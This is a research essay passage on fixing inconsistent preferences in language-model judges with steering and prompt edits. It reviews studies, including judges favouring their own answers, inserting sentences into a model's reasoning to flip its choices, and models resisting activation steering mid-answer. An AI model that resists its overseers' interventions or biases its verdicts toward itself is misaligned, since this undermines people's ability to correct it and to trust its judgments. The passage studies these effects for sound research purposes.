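Steering may fail to change a model's decisions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B move through a text-based grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. A nonlinear probe on the activations at the end of its reasoning predicted how settled the model was on a move, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers then added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations at the same tokens. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing all the activations at up to 12 tokens with those from another decision worked better, but even at the best layer it produced the other decision's move in only 20.8% of cases.

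These results show again that information a probe can read from a model may be of little use for changing its behaviour, although this probe predicted how settled the model was, not which move it would choose. The researchers also say that other layers or kinds of edit might work. Gilg and colleagues' success with Gemma suggests that some directions do control choices, but they failed with Qwen, which is a reason to test each model separately.

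An intervention can also work on average but fail on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. On several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer for almost half of the inputs. The effect often depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels when computing the steering direction.

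This label dependence would be a particular problem for preference cycles. Suppose a direction is meant to strengthen the better option but works only when that option is labeled A. Its effect then changes from one comparison to the next, like the bonus for coming first that produced the earlier cycle among options A, B and C. The intervention could add cycles while appearing to improve the average choice. Researchers can detect this by reporting the effect separately for each label and presentation order.

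A direction can also correct the mistakes it targets but damage other choices. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tested steering on judges that unfairly favoured their own answers. Three of the four directions reversed 97% of the biased verdicts, compared with 49% for additional training and none for a prompt that warned about the bias. But some of the directions also reversed many verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own answer. These directions seem to have made the judge favour its own answers less, whether or not they were better.

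Correct arrows usually outnumber wrong ones in a preference graph, so a repair with side effects of this kind can add more errors than it removes. Suppose 10% of a judge's 1,225 choices are wrong. A repair that corrects 97% of the wrong choices but also reverses 15% of the correct ones would raise the number of wrong choices from about 120 to about 170.

### What should count as success?

Researchers should write down the criteria before they see the test results, because an intervention has many settings to choose from. Gilg and colleagues, for example, chose the range of steering strengths they display after looking at the larger evaluation, guided by a check that the model's text remained coherent. That is a sensible way to explore a new effect, but in a test of a repair it would let researchers pick the strength that happened to remove the most cycles.

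The first criterion is that the repair reduces the number of preference cycles in excess of the noise baseline on the test set. A reasonable threshold would be a reduction of at least half, with a 95% interval that excludes zero, and larger than the reduction from any of the 20 random interventions. Smaller effects may be real, but averaging over both option orders or asking more often would probably achieve as much with less effort.

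The second criterion is that the intervention doesn't reduce the model's agreement with people, or with the facts, on pairs that have an answer. An intervention can meet the first criterion and still fail this one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that reasoning made verdicts more accurate but less transitive, so an intervention that reversed both effects would do exactly that. The second criterion also needs a numerical limit on the loss. If the intervention changes whether the model is right on 10% of 1,225 pairs, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is about 1.8 percentage points, and it is larger after accounting for pairs that share options. A study of this size can rule out a loss of several points, but not a loss of one point.

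The third criterion is that a repair should not reduce the model's other abilities. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering affects both a model's leaning towards a target and its ability to give a valid answer. As the steering grew stronger, the leaning increased steadily, then levelled off. The probability of a valid answer was highest with almost no steering and fell as the strength increased in either direction.

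For a forced choice between A and B, the corresponding check is Buchanan and Foster's completeness index, the total probability of the permitted answers. Researchers should also test knowledge, safety and instruction-following, since the damage can be limited to one area. When Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained a 24-billion-parameter judge by a standard method, its agreement with people rose from 69.0% to 71.5% on three benchmarks but fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on safety comparisons. They hadn't tuned the training, so a better training setup might avoid the loss.

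### How a repair could pass these tests and still mislead

An intervention can lower some measures of inconsistency by making the model more indifferent. Moving every choice probability halfway towards 1/2, for instance from 0.8 to 0.65, halves the strong stochastic transitivity deficit without reversing any preference. A completely indifferent model can have a cycle rate of zero or about 25%, depending on how the researcher handles ties. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that allowing ties also raises the largest possible number of inconsistent triples among four options from two to four. Researchers should therefore fix the rule for ties in advance and report the average distance of choice probabilities from 1/2 alongside the number of cycles.

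The intervention may also replace a mixture of considerations with one consistent bias. A judge that always picks the longer answer has no cycles, and neither does a model that chooses names alphabetically, which one of the wordings tested by Blumer and colleagues made a model do almost every time. The second criterion detects this kind of bias when pairs have correct answers. For moral dilemmas or names, researchers can check whether the repaired ranking closely follows something irrelevant, such as the length of an option's description or its place in the file. They should also shuffle the options within and between prompts, so that a model that always picks the first option doesn't appear consistent.

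A third risk is that a repair removes a coherent minority view along with the inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues found two roughly opposite orderings in human answers to the moral dilemmas. If a language model had learned both, an intervention could remove its inconsistencies by suppressing the less common one. This would be harder to detect because the result may look reasonable, and no fact or majority verdict would count against it. One test is to ask the model to answer from each point of view before and after the intervention. If it could express the minority ordering before but can't afterwards, the repair has removed that view.

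For the same reason, eliminating all preference cycles may be the wrong goal. Huang and colleagues gained a small advantage by adding a cyclic part to a reward model, which is weak evidence that cycles carry useful information. A repair aimed at a known error, such as position bias, does not require assuming that cycles carry no useful information.

Finally, a repair may work only on the prompts researchers used to develop it. Huang and Liu edited the neuron that affects Qwen3-4B's preference for the number 17, and the edit changed the model's answer on the prompt they had selected. They then tried a slightly stronger edit on a new wording, "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive." The edit closed only 3.3% of the gap between 17 and the competing number, and the model still answered 17. Measuring the gap showed that the edit was far from succeeding, which the unchanged answer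 alone could not show.

Changing the persona could be just as disruptive, since Gilg and colleagues' probe did not transfer to a persona trained into Qwen's weights. The final measurement should therefore include wordings, answer labels and at least one persona that were not used to choose the intervention. If the repair works only with the original prompt, a developer could still use it in a judge with a fixed prompt, but not in a general chatbot.

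### Closed models and models that reason

Outside researchers can't run this experiment on models whose weights are private, such as Claude. Even open weights don't guarantee access. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 64 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters but could intervene on only 41 of their 50 main judges, because intervening required software that exposed the right layers and enough memory to hold the model. Results from open models also may not carry over to closed ones. When the researchers trained a probe on some judges and applied it to another without new labels, agreement with people rose by 8 percentage points on LLMBar but fell by 1 point on JudgeBench and 3 points on RewardBench 2.

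Users of closed models can still change the prompt, but this is not a reliable substitute for internal repairs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) put each model's own stated ranking of 16 values into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A few small models then made choices that matched their ranking somewhat better, but many others did worse, including the Claude models, which did so consistently. For closed models, averaging over orders and repairing the output remain safer options.

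Reasoning raises a different problem, because the choice may form long before the model writes its answer. Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS 20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move each time. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and in the median decision it settled about halfway through the reasoning. Intervening at the end of the reasoning may therefore be too late, which could partly explain why steering had so little effect in that study.

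Editing the reasoning text had a far larger effect. The researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model switched every time when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was above 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

This suggests a way to study cycles in reasoning models. Liu and colleagues suspected that reasoning makes verdicts less transitive because the model applies different standards in different comparisons. Researchers could test this by taking the standard from one of the three comparisons in a cycle, such as "accuracy matters more than style", and inserting it into the reasoning for all three. If this removes cycles more often than inserting a neutral sentence of the same length, changing standards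 probably contributed to them. The inserted sentence must not name a winner, since Okcu and colleagues' results show that naming one would be enough to change most choices.

A model can also undo an intervention during a long answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics while they explained something. When asked how to calculate a probability, Llama-3.3-70B began to write about body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question, although the steering continued. It recovered like this in 3.8% of responses, while four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. When prompted to watch for going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 14.8% of responses.

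Steering that slightly changes a preference is less conspicuous than steering that suddenly changes the topic, so models may resist it less. But McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same resistance could block beneficial steering. Testing a repair only on one-letter answers would never reveal this resistance, because such answers leave the model no room to correct itself.

Researchers therefore have to sample complete answers to learn how a reasoning model will behave in use. Testing 20 random interventions on 50 options would require 490,000 answers. Starting with 20 options would reduce this to 76,000. Those options form only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but that is enough to detect a large effect and decide whether the full experiment is worth running.
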